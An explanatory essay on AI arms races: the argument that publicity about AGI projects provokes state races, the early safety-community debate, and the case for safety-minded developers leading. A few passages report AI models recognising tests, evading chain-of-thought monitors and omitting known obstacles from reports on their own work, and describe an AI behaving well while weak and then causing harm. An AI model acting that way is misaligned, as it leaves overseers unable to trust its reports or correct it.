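# AI arms races and the case for a safety-minded leader

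## What an AI arms race is and who is in one

An AI arms race is a competition in which states build up artificial intelligence as a source of military power, mainly because their rivals are doing so. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have long argued that public attention to a project building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would start such a race, with each government trying to build it first. Others reply that a race will come anyway, and that it will be less dangerous if safety-minded researchers start and lead it than if corporations or militaries lead it.

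### The terms of the argument

AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A chess program isn't AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A system that could draft a contract, debug software and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a professional, would be much closer. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires it to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Loose definitions may be one reason why a few writers say AGI has already arrived, while the experts who answered a large survey in 2023 estimated a 50% chance that AI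 would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Such a system could design better vaccines, weapons and negotiating strategies than any team of people. The term has become less precise in Washington, where President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 in September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. VOV, a Vietnamese broadcaster, notes in its analysis *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược* that the order does not mean machines have surpassed human intelligence.

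An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Suppose a laboratory's AI finds a way to train the next model with half the computing power. That model is a better researcher, so it finds the next saving sooner, and its successor finds another sooner still. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, and nobody knows whether they would. Everitt and colleagues describe objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns and that a dog would not beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. In response, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Rendall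 and colleagues cite sceptics who expect that even brilliant ideas would have to wait for procurement and production.

In an arms race, rivals build up military power mainly in response to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons, each citing the other's missiles as the reason to build more. If two armies buy radios in the same year just because radios are useful, they are not in an arms race.

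Such a race can begin without anyone wanting it, through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose Washington builds a huge computing cluster to defend American networks. Beijing cannot see from outside whether AI is being trained there to repair software or to break into it, so it builds a cluster too, and Washington then feels less safe than before. AI may be unusually prone to this. A spy satellite can count planes and missiles, but AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may look at the same technology and reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

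A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or disarm every rival. A state whose AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that let nothing through, would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and other analysts expect spies to erode any advantage quickly. Even if both objections are right, a government that merely fears losing its deterrent may become quick to attack in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues point out. The prospect of a decisive advantage also makes the contest look winner-take-all.

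### Three contests with one name

People use "AI race" for at least three things. The most visible is the commercial contest, in which firms compete for customers. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it charged software developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Google had just released Gemini 4 Neon at less than half the price of the frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. Several firms can do well in this contest at once, including the one that comes second.

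Armed forces are meanwhile adopting AI for weapons, intelligence and cyber operations. This military contest needs only narrow AI, meaning systems that work in one domain, such as software that picks out vehicles in satellite pictures. It is also dangerous, because automated warfare leaves commanders less time to decide, and a weak state that is losing ground might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention a precedent, the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. Of the three contests, this one is closest to a traditional arms race, and it could go on for decades without anyone building AGI.

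The third is the contest among firms or states to reach AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The prize is what the winner could do with the technology. At most one party can get it, and nobody does if the winner cannot control what it has built.

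The old exchange about attention and safety-minded leaders concerns the contest to reach AGI, above all the moment when governments take it up for military reasons, so evidence about the other two contests tells us less about it than it seems to. A price war between OpenAI and Google does not show that states are racing to AGI, and neither does an army's purchase of targeting software. Public debate often confuses these contests. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, American politicians treated the company's release as a move by a rival power. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recalls that within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

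Still, the contests reinforce one another. Better products attract investment, which pays for the chips and training runs a developer needs to build AGI. And because the leading models are general-purpose, a product that a firm sells to banks may also be useful for espionage or attack. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI first let only vetted security teams use its most capable cyber model, then put models with comparable capabilities on open sale two weeks later. OpenAI also made the new models refuse more of the riskier requests, so an ordinary buyer can do less with them than their capabilities suggest. But a government has to consider what a model could do if someone removed or evaded those refusals. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to AGI to speed up the development of military AI.

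### What a developer gives up for safety

Rendall and colleagues say that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than developing safe AGI. In practice, a cautious developer spends more time and computing power and loses sales.

A laboratory that finishes training a model in March and tests it until May gives a rival with an equally good model two months of sales. If it also keeps the model from its own engineers during that time, they can't use it to build the next one, and that may be a greater loss than the sales. OpenAI faced a version of this choice with GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened the model's use inside the company, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

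Safety research uses the same scarce chips as a developer's other work. If a developer gives a fifth of its computing power to safety experiments, and its progress depends only on the computing power that remains, a model that would have taken ten months takes twelve and a half. Real progress is not strictly proportional to computing power, but staff who want to run a large safety experiment still need machines that their colleagues want for training.

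Restrictions can also make a product worse. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI tightened its default limits on high-risk cybersecurity requests. It acknowledged that the limits obstruct some legitimate research on software flaws and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. A developer that withholds a model altogether earns no revenue from it during the delay.

How much a delay matters depends on who is behind. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months, so two months of extra testing would use up a third of the American lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, concluded that "every month counts".

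Testing whether a model is safe may also be getting harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when people were testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that evaluations will become more misleading over time, so a model with the same scores as the last one may be less safe. If he is right, developers will need longer and cleverer tests to be as confident in a new model's safety as they were in the last one's.

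Some precautions don't slow a developer down. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their own work, and a model that reported them honestly would be safer and sell better. The trade-off between safety and speed is greatest for precautions that customers and generals do not want to pay for, such as months spent looking for a danger that may not exist.

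### Who is competing in late 2026

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the race, and they are close together. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon stood at 61 in mid-November on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores AI models. That was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If any of the three slowed down alone, it would have two American rivals to worry about before any Chinese one.

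The leading Chinese developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them let anyone download their best models for free, which has made the models popular abroad but hard to earn money from. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power as China, and that Chinese developers could not keep up without American chips. This dependence gives the US government a power over the race that no company has.

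Political leaders were describing AI as a source of national power well before the technology gave them much reason to. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world, and China published a plan to become the global leader in it by 2030. The evidence on capabilities has since changed quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI was still planning as though each new model might reach "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level on its scale of dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 3 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the top level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a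 person guiding each step. Military cyber commands do this kind of work, and the model can do it without being AGI.

GPT-6.2 Astra went further in November. In OpenAI's own test on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August, the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. However, in a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target.

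A second threshold, for AI self-improvement, is more directly relevant to AGI. It measures a model's ability to contribute to making AI systems better. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of that generation's models reached the High level. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach it. OpenAI's tests included diagnosing failed research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. A model can pass them and still be far from able to run a research programme, so the result does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. But it gives governments some reason to suspect that whoever leads in AI could use AI to extend that lead.

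The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, describe the contest very differently. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). President Xi Jinping has called for international cooperation and said that no single country should develop AI alone.

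Neither the United States nor China is behaving quite as if it were racing to build AGI. The United States has loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. However, they base their judgement on what China says and does in public, which might look much the same if it were racing in secret.

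## The argument that attention to an AGI project starts an arms race

A government that is not racing to AGI today might start once it believes that someone else is close to building it. Some people therefore think that publicity about an AGI project is dangerous in itself, however careful the people who run the project are. Their argument has four steps:

1. AGI would give the first state to control it a decisive advantage over every other state.
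2. A visible and credible project shows governments that AGI is within reach.
3. Each government fears being second more than it fears the technology.
4. Governments therefore fund projects of their own, seize private ones or attack foreign ones, and the projects cut safety work to save time.

A laboratory could start an arms race without meaning to. Suppose it gives a public demonstration to attract investors. Analysts in a foreign intelligence agency also watch it, and tell their ministers that AGI now looks five years away instead of thirty. The ministers, who had been content to wait, fund a crash programme and order its managers to catch up, so the managers skip tests that the laboratory would have run.

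The conclusion depends on all four steps, and critics have raised objections to each. Experts disagree about whether AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes differing views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spreads them, coming first is worth much less. Even a large lead may be worth little to a state that won't use it. *Winning arms races*, an essay on Gwern's website, points out that the United States could in theory have kept its nuclear supremacy by following the mathematician John von Neumann's advice and bombing Moscow at once. It was never going to do that, and its monopoly ended in 1949. This is a good reason to doubt the value of winning, but it is less reassuring to a government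 that expects to lose, which has to guess whether the winner will hold back.

Other critics accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage but deny that a sensible government would respond by racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence is that powerful, a race to build it makes war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other is doing the same, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that racing is in nobody's interest.

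The attention argument is a prediction about what frightened governments will do, and they could race by mistake even if *Against racing to AGI* is right about what they should do. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A minister who believes that may choose to race before finding out whether Beijing can be trusted.

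It is also unclear whether government involvement would make things worse. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that existing American law probably allows the government to take control of AGI as a military technology. Government control might reduce the number of people able to build systems that could take over the world, but the essay warns that it could also concentrate power in dangerous hands and make the race more hostile.

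### The early debate

In the early 2000s, few people discussed this. Many of those who did wrote to SL4, a mailing list about the consequences of superintelligence. Some worked for or supported the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit. The institute wanted the first powerful AI to be "Friendly", meaning it would care about human beings and keep caring about them as it improved itself.

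Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, proposed a way to do this in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on that. He also advised designers not to give people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design.

The proposal was supposed to remove much of the motive. Kaj Sotala (2007) explained in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* that a perfect version would produce the same kind of world whoever built it. A general would gain nothing by seizing the project instead of leaving it alone. This reply tries to remove the fear of being second, and it doesn't require secrecy. However, rivals would have to believe that the design was as impartial as its makers claimed. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *International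 Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thought the proposal was less likely to succeed in a cold war, when Americans might refuse to include Chinese values at all.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that the institute was neglecting politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he disputed its claim that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The institute had also argued that regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to make AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that the corporations and governments that owned the biggest computers, not the researchers, would decide what their AIs valued. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. He wanted a strong public movement to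 demand regulation and an agency to monitor AI development, which would require a great deal of public attention.

After reading Yudkowsky's proposal, Hibbard returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005). He took the proposal's advice not to give people a motive to fight as a recommendation to ignore the politics of AI design. He found the passage explaining this confused, but understood it to mean that well-meaning and malicious designers were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI. He objected that this left the institute with only one plan, to build AI before anyone else, and he could not see the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

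Hibbard also did not think that winning would help. He predicted that the US government would take over the project and threaten the researchers with prison if they continued or publicised their work. As a precedent, he cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied in 1977 for a patent on an encryption device. By Hibbard's account, the government stepped in because the device threatened its ability to read foreign codes. He added that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography research, so the case is also evidence that such control may not last.

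Hibbard accepted the attention argument's premise that governments will seize AGI projects, but disagreed about what alerts the governments. He pointed out that the Department of Defense had already invested enormously in AI and was certain to understand what AGI would mean for national security. If so, a small group gains little by keeping quiet about politics and loses the chance to influence the rules.

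Still, the arms race was not one of the standard objections of the period. None of Sotala's fourteen objections is that an AGI project might start one. He mentions competing nations only when he discusses using AIs purely as advisers. He argues that a country whose AI acted on its own could react faster than one that waited for human decisions, so each country would be tempted to let its AI act without waiting for people. Thomas McCabe's SL4 post *Singularity Objections* (2008) answered objections about exponential growth, and in that discussion mentioned war only as something that might delay the technology. McCabe replied that even the Second World War had not slowed technological progress.

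The philosopher David Chalmers came closer in 2010, in a footnote that Tomasik quotes. Chalmers had discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, including whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI first. Chalmers inferred that an arms race might begin once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do. The group's answer fits the claim that governments fear being second more than they fear the technology, though this was an informal conversation with people who did not make policy.

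### Why a lead of months might matter

In a 2011 extended abstract for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong compared a race to an intelligence explosion with the race to build the atomic bomb. They found three important differences: a small lead in research could become a huge military lead, the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce.

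They worried about the pace of invention after an intelligence explosion. A state might have sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and use it to speed up all its other research. A rival only months behind could then be many technological generations behind. They did not expect AI weapons by themselves to upset the balance between major powers, because a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with its older weapons, including nuclear ones.

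Suppose a new generation of military technology normally takes ten years to develop, and AI researchers speed up the work a hundredfold. Each generation would then take about five weeks. A country with a six-month lead would develop five generations before its rival's intelligence explosion begins. That is fifty years of progress at the normal rate, roughly the difference between the propeller fighters of 1941 and the stealth aircraft of 1991. Shulman and Armstrong think a lead this large is much more likely than a single-generation lead to let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

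If AI only doubles the pace of research, the same six months produce one year of progress, and the rival is in little danger. So the case depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, and also on how quickly the results leak. For Shulman and Armstrong, one of the main things to investigate is the balance between growth inside one project and the spread of technology to others.

They use nuclear history to estimate the likely size of a lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The shortest gap was three years, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the American lead over China in AI is much shorter, at about six months. A hundredfold speed-up would make even that lead dangerous, but with a modest speed-up it might not matter much.

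The second difference is that an AI could cause a catastrophe while its makers are still developing it, whereas a nuclear weapon is mainly dangerous when somebody uses it. Manhattan Project scientists did have one comparable worry, that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and physicists confirmed it more formally only after the tests. Because the risk looked so small, we can't learn much from the episode about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a larger risk.

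With AI, the risk may be much larger. Shulman and Armstrong cite an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that acquiring resources and defending itself would help an AI achieve a wide variety of goals. Such an AI might behave well in safety tests while it was weak, then cause great harm after improving itself. Shulman and Armstrong think careful developers with plenty of time could very probably avoid this by abandoning the riskiest approaches.

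A race takes that time away. An accident would threaten everyone, but the winner would keep most of the benefit of being first, so each competitor has a reason to risk other people's lives. More computing power, for example, lets a competitor run an AI faster or in many copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise the work in detail. Shulman and Armstrong add that the states most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

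### Why a treaty would be worth more and harder to get

Shulman and Armstrong conclude that states have more to gain from arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons. When another country gets the bomb, its neighbours can usually rely on deterrence or a nuclear-armed ally, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every state to the risk of an accident and of domination by whoever controlled the AI. Even the likely winner of a race would benefit from an agreement to go more slowly, because an accident would destroy it too.

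But an agreement would require states to give up a lot. AI brings large economic and humanitarian benefits at every step, and politicians would find it hard to restrict them to guard against a distant and unfamiliar danger. Shulman and Armstrong therefore think an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They are more hopeful about agreements under which states develop AI in a controlled way and share the benefits.

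Verification is another obstacle. Inspectors searching for a bomb programme can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong assumed that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout each country. This part of their case is now out of date, because leading developers train their models in huge data centres full of specialised chips. These centres are much easier to find than an office of programmers, although inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were being used for.

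Enforcement may be harder to fix. Other states can punish a state after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but one that secretly completes an intelligence explosion may be powerful enough to ignore them.

Shulman and Armstrong see one possible way out of the arms race, if early AI systems give one state a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. That state could then enforce safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" with the next steps. Shulman and Armstrong do not explain why other states would trust it to do so.

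All this supports the attention argument's claims about the stakes. It gives less support to the claim that publicity starts the race, because Shulman and Armstrong ask what would follow if states took AI seriously and leave open what would make them do so.

### The case for keeping quiet

Anyone who thinks that attention starts races has a reason to be discreet. Developers can hide their progress, or at least avoid showing it off, and writers can avoid publicizing the race. When Tomasik mentioned AI arms races to a friend, the friend suggested not publicizing the idea, because if it spread, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time to prepare and to work on Friendly AI.

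Tomasik published the idea anyway and also posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people from the SL4 circle later gathered. In the comments on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one reader was amazed that he had published an essay about whether people should discuss its subject publicly. Tomasik replied that he had first discussed whether to post it in two private conversations, and that the consensus was in favour. Consulting others is a remedy for what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can release information, the person who most underestimates the harm is likely to release it, even if all the others would have kept quiet.

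One commenter wanted to go further. They thought governments might overlook AGI until it was too late to build it first, and suggested encouraging them to overlook it. Another was uneasy because warning people about the dangers of AI also means telling them how powerful it is. This is a problem for safety campaigners, because a government persuaded that AI is the key to the future may decide to develop it for the military instead of restricting it.

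Tomasik himself had a gut feeling that talking about arms races is "not too risky", and he gave several reasons. The basic idea was already in popular films, so nobody could contain it. Governments can't design inspections or restrictions for a technology they don't understand. Thinking about the problem decades in advance would give them time to negotiate and make them less likely to panic. He had never heard anyone else criticise analysts for talking too much about ordinary military arms races, though he admitted that people who thought it dangerous would tend to keep quiet. A concrete account of an arms race also makes a more persuasive case for international cooperation than a general wish for harmony. If discussion did prove too dangerous, he suggested that people could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI.

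The first of these reasons is stronger now than when he gave it, because Washington and Beijing both openly treat AI as a source of national power. His hope for early negotiation is weaker, because he assumed that strong AI was decades away. He also observed in 2013 that most AI research seemed to be public, so a country could delay without losing much ground. But the leading companies no longer publish most of what a rival would need.

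Other LessWrong users doubted that attention would start a race. They pointed out that campaigners were trying to publicise the risks of AGI more than its capabilities, and asked why well-informed politicians would race when they might cooperate. Those who favoured caution cited the atomic scientists, whose warnings had not prevented the nuclear arms race, but a sceptic replied that this was only one example.

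Tomasik also questioned whether a race between governments would be the worst outcome. Two governments might agree to a treaty, and each could punish the other later for cheating. A dozen private developers would find it far harder to coordinate. Once governments recognised the danger, they might halt private development, although he conceded that government interest would first encourage companies to hurry.

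### What secrecy costs

A developer that hides its work from foreign governments usually has to hide it from the public too. Outsiders can't check its safety tests or object to the values it gives its AI, and voters can't demand rules for a project they have never heard of. In the LessWrong discussion of Tomasik's essay, one commenter observed that a small, top-secret team has no need to compromise with anyone over whose wishes its AI will serve. Foreign governments would be right to worry about such a team. Secrecy also undermines the other remedy for a race, which is to make an AI so impartial that nobody minds who builds it.

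Secrecy also keeps developers from learning from one another. Tomasik cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that competing teams couldn't share what they discovered about controlling AI. If one laboratory found a reliable test for deception, its rivals would go on using worse ones. Tomasik adds that they also wouldn't share discoveries about capability, which would slow everyone down. He is unsure which effect is larger. A developer could publish its safety methods and withhold its discoveries about capability, but some safety methods reveal how the model works.

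The harm from secrecy is clearest for treaties, because governments can't verify limits on projects they don't know exist. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* therefore recommends a path so open and verifiable that no rational state would prefer to develop AI alone and in secret. In the model in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, however, public knowledge of capabilities makes people better off only when winning the race is not too decisive.

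A secret project may also fail to stay secret, and then it can be more alarming than an open one. In the comments on Tomasik's essay, the economist James Miller posted imaginary speeches by an American president from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, the United States and China both have small hidden programmes, and China's employs just twenty software engineers. The president considers proposing that each side monitor the other, but rejects the idea because either could show inspectors a fake programme while the real one continued elsewhere. He orders his own team to proceed quickly.

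In a second speech, American spies have located a large Chinese facility that will finish a few months ahead of its American competitor, and the president bombs it. In the last speech, the spies learn that China is about to activate its AI, but they can't find out where. The Chinese premier denies that any programme exists. The president decides that the only reliable way to stop it is to kill almost everyone in China, and orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs.

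These are stories, and a real president would probably be much more reluctant to start a nuclear war. They also don't support the case for openness, since the Chinese laboratory that the president bombs is the one that the spies can find. But a government that knows where a rival's project is and how far it has got can at least bargain over it or ask to inspect it. If the government knows only that the project exists, officials whose job is to prepare for the worst are likely to overestimate the rival's progress.

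In 2026, the governments that matter most already know about the idea of AGI, but a laboratory can still hide how good its newest model is at AI research. A rival would badly want that information before deciding whether to race, and an inspector would need it to verify any agreement not to race.

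## The reply that safety-minded researchers should lead

The American and Chinese governments already know about AGI, so one laboratory's silence would do little to prevent a race. People who want safety-minded researchers to lead therefore compare a race won by a careless company or an army with one won by a careful developer. If a race is coming regardless, careful researchers who stay out can't stop it and only make it more likely that someone careless reaches AGI first.

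Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defends its existence this way. One version of the argument, which the Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted to mock it, is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so the world is safer if some of the leading developers care a great deal about safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple, mostly data and computing power, that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He also thinks that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to make them stop.

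The case for a safety-minded leader fails if the race was avoidable, because careful researchers who joined it would have helped create the danger they wanted to manage. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win. It argues that people who describe AI as a matter of national survival make the dangerous world they describe more likely.

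Amodei's account of his own career raises a similar doubt. In a 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that when he worked at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, he and his future co-founders were among the first to expect that AI would keep improving simply with more data and computing power. Many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. So some of the people who now call the technology inevitable did a great deal to persuade others that it was possible. Somebody else would probably have tried the same thing before long. Still, the claim that a race will happen anyway is much easier to defend in 2026, when the race would continue if any one developer quit, than it was in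 2019.

The argument also fails if the newcomer speeds up the race too much. A new developer attracts investment, trains researchers who may later leave for other companies, and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Even if others would build AGI "nearly as fast" without it, safety researchers might lose several months they need.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a careless developer is going to win the race, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe. If a careful developer won instead, the chance would be 10%. But the careful developer's entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins.

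If the newcomer is certain to lead, the risk falls from 30% to 15%, and joining is clearly worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the faster race added 20 percentage points, which is the difference in risk between a careless leader and a careful one.

But no newcomer is certain to lead. If its chance is one in two, the risk is halfway between 10% and 30%, plus 5 points for the faster race, which makes 25%. If its chance is one in four, the risk is 30%, exactly what it would have been if the newcomer had stayed out. In general, joining lowers the risk only if

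*chance of leading × (risk under a careless leader − risk under a careful leader) > risk added by a faster race.*

This still assumes that the race was coming anyway. Suppose instead that it might not have come, that the risk without a race is 5%, and that the newcomer's entry makes a race certain. The newcomer then needs to be fairly sure that others would have raced without it:

| Newcomer's chance of leading | Risk if it joins | Joining helps only if the chance of a race anyway was above |
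|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 40% |
| 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 25% | 80% |
| 25% | 30% | 100%, so never |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Someone who thinks no developer knows how to control a superintelligence might put the risk under a careful leader at 28% instead of 10%. Joining would then increase the risk even if the newcomer were certain to lead.

A newcomer can also do some good without leading. If it has a one-in-four chance of leading, and its example would persuade a careless winner to take precautions that cut the risk from 30% to 26%, the total risk falls to 27%. The gain is small, but it shows why people who make this argument care about influence as well as speed.

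### How a careful leader could help

The most direct way for a leader to reduce risk is to use its lead for safety work before taking a dangerous step. Aschenbrenner says in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a leader might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to safety research. A developer two years ahead could do this without losing its lead, but one only two months ahead would have no margin, and Aschenbrenner expects it would race on for fear of being overtaken.

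For a safety-minded leader to reduce the danger, it must recognise the dangerous step before taking it, and the extra months must make the AI safer. Theft could also erase the lead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories. Anyone who stole an automated AI researcher and took fewer precautions could reach superintelligence before the laboratory that built it. The United States' lead may also be too short to allow a long pause. If Chinese models are about six months behind, as 80,000 Hours estimates, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead.

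A careful developer can also set practices that others copy, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Other companies published their own within a few months. A developer doesn't need to be ahead to have this influence, but competitors must be paying attention and the practice must not cost them much. Publishing a policy costs little, but keeping a finished model off the market for half a year is expensive, and a competitor that declines to do the same gains customers.

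In published notes on Anthropic's 2023 essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that it did not discuss how the company would affect other laboratories, or whether they would pay any attention to its safety work. He also asked why Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would resist their enormous incentives to accelerate. By 2026 Amodei said that good examples would not be enough. He said some companies had been so negligent about the sexualisation of children in their models that he doubted they would deal with harder dangers, and that the worst developers could endanger everyone even if the best behaved well. He concluded that legislation was the only solution.

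That makes a third kind of influence important, the standing to inform governments and help them reach agreements. The developer with the most advanced model is likely to see new dangers first and can demonstrate them to officials. Its warnings may also be more believable than a campaigner's, because it stands to lose money if the government acts on them. But officials have to listen and believe that the company isn't just asking for rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic's record is mixed by Amodei's own account. California and New York passed laws it supported that require large developers to disclose their safety practices, but he says policymakers in Washington have largely rejected its proposals for chip export controls and careful regulation.

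Finally, a leader may be valuable because it keeps a worse actor from winning. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, with robot police that never mutiny and lie detectors that expose every dissident. If he is right, a free country's victory might be worth having even if its developers were no more careful about accidents than the dictator's. This depends on the AI obeying its owners, because an AI that nobody controls is dangerous whoever builds it. It also depends on the winner continuing to behave better than the loser would have. Amodei ranks by severity those he thinks might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, the governments of democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one.

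Keeping AI out of worse hands can conflict with using a lead to work on safety. Amodei accepts that there is "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead. Someone who fears a dictator much more than an accident will want to use very little of the lead for safety.

### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gives another reason for taking part. It thinks some of the most important safety research is possible only on the most capable models.

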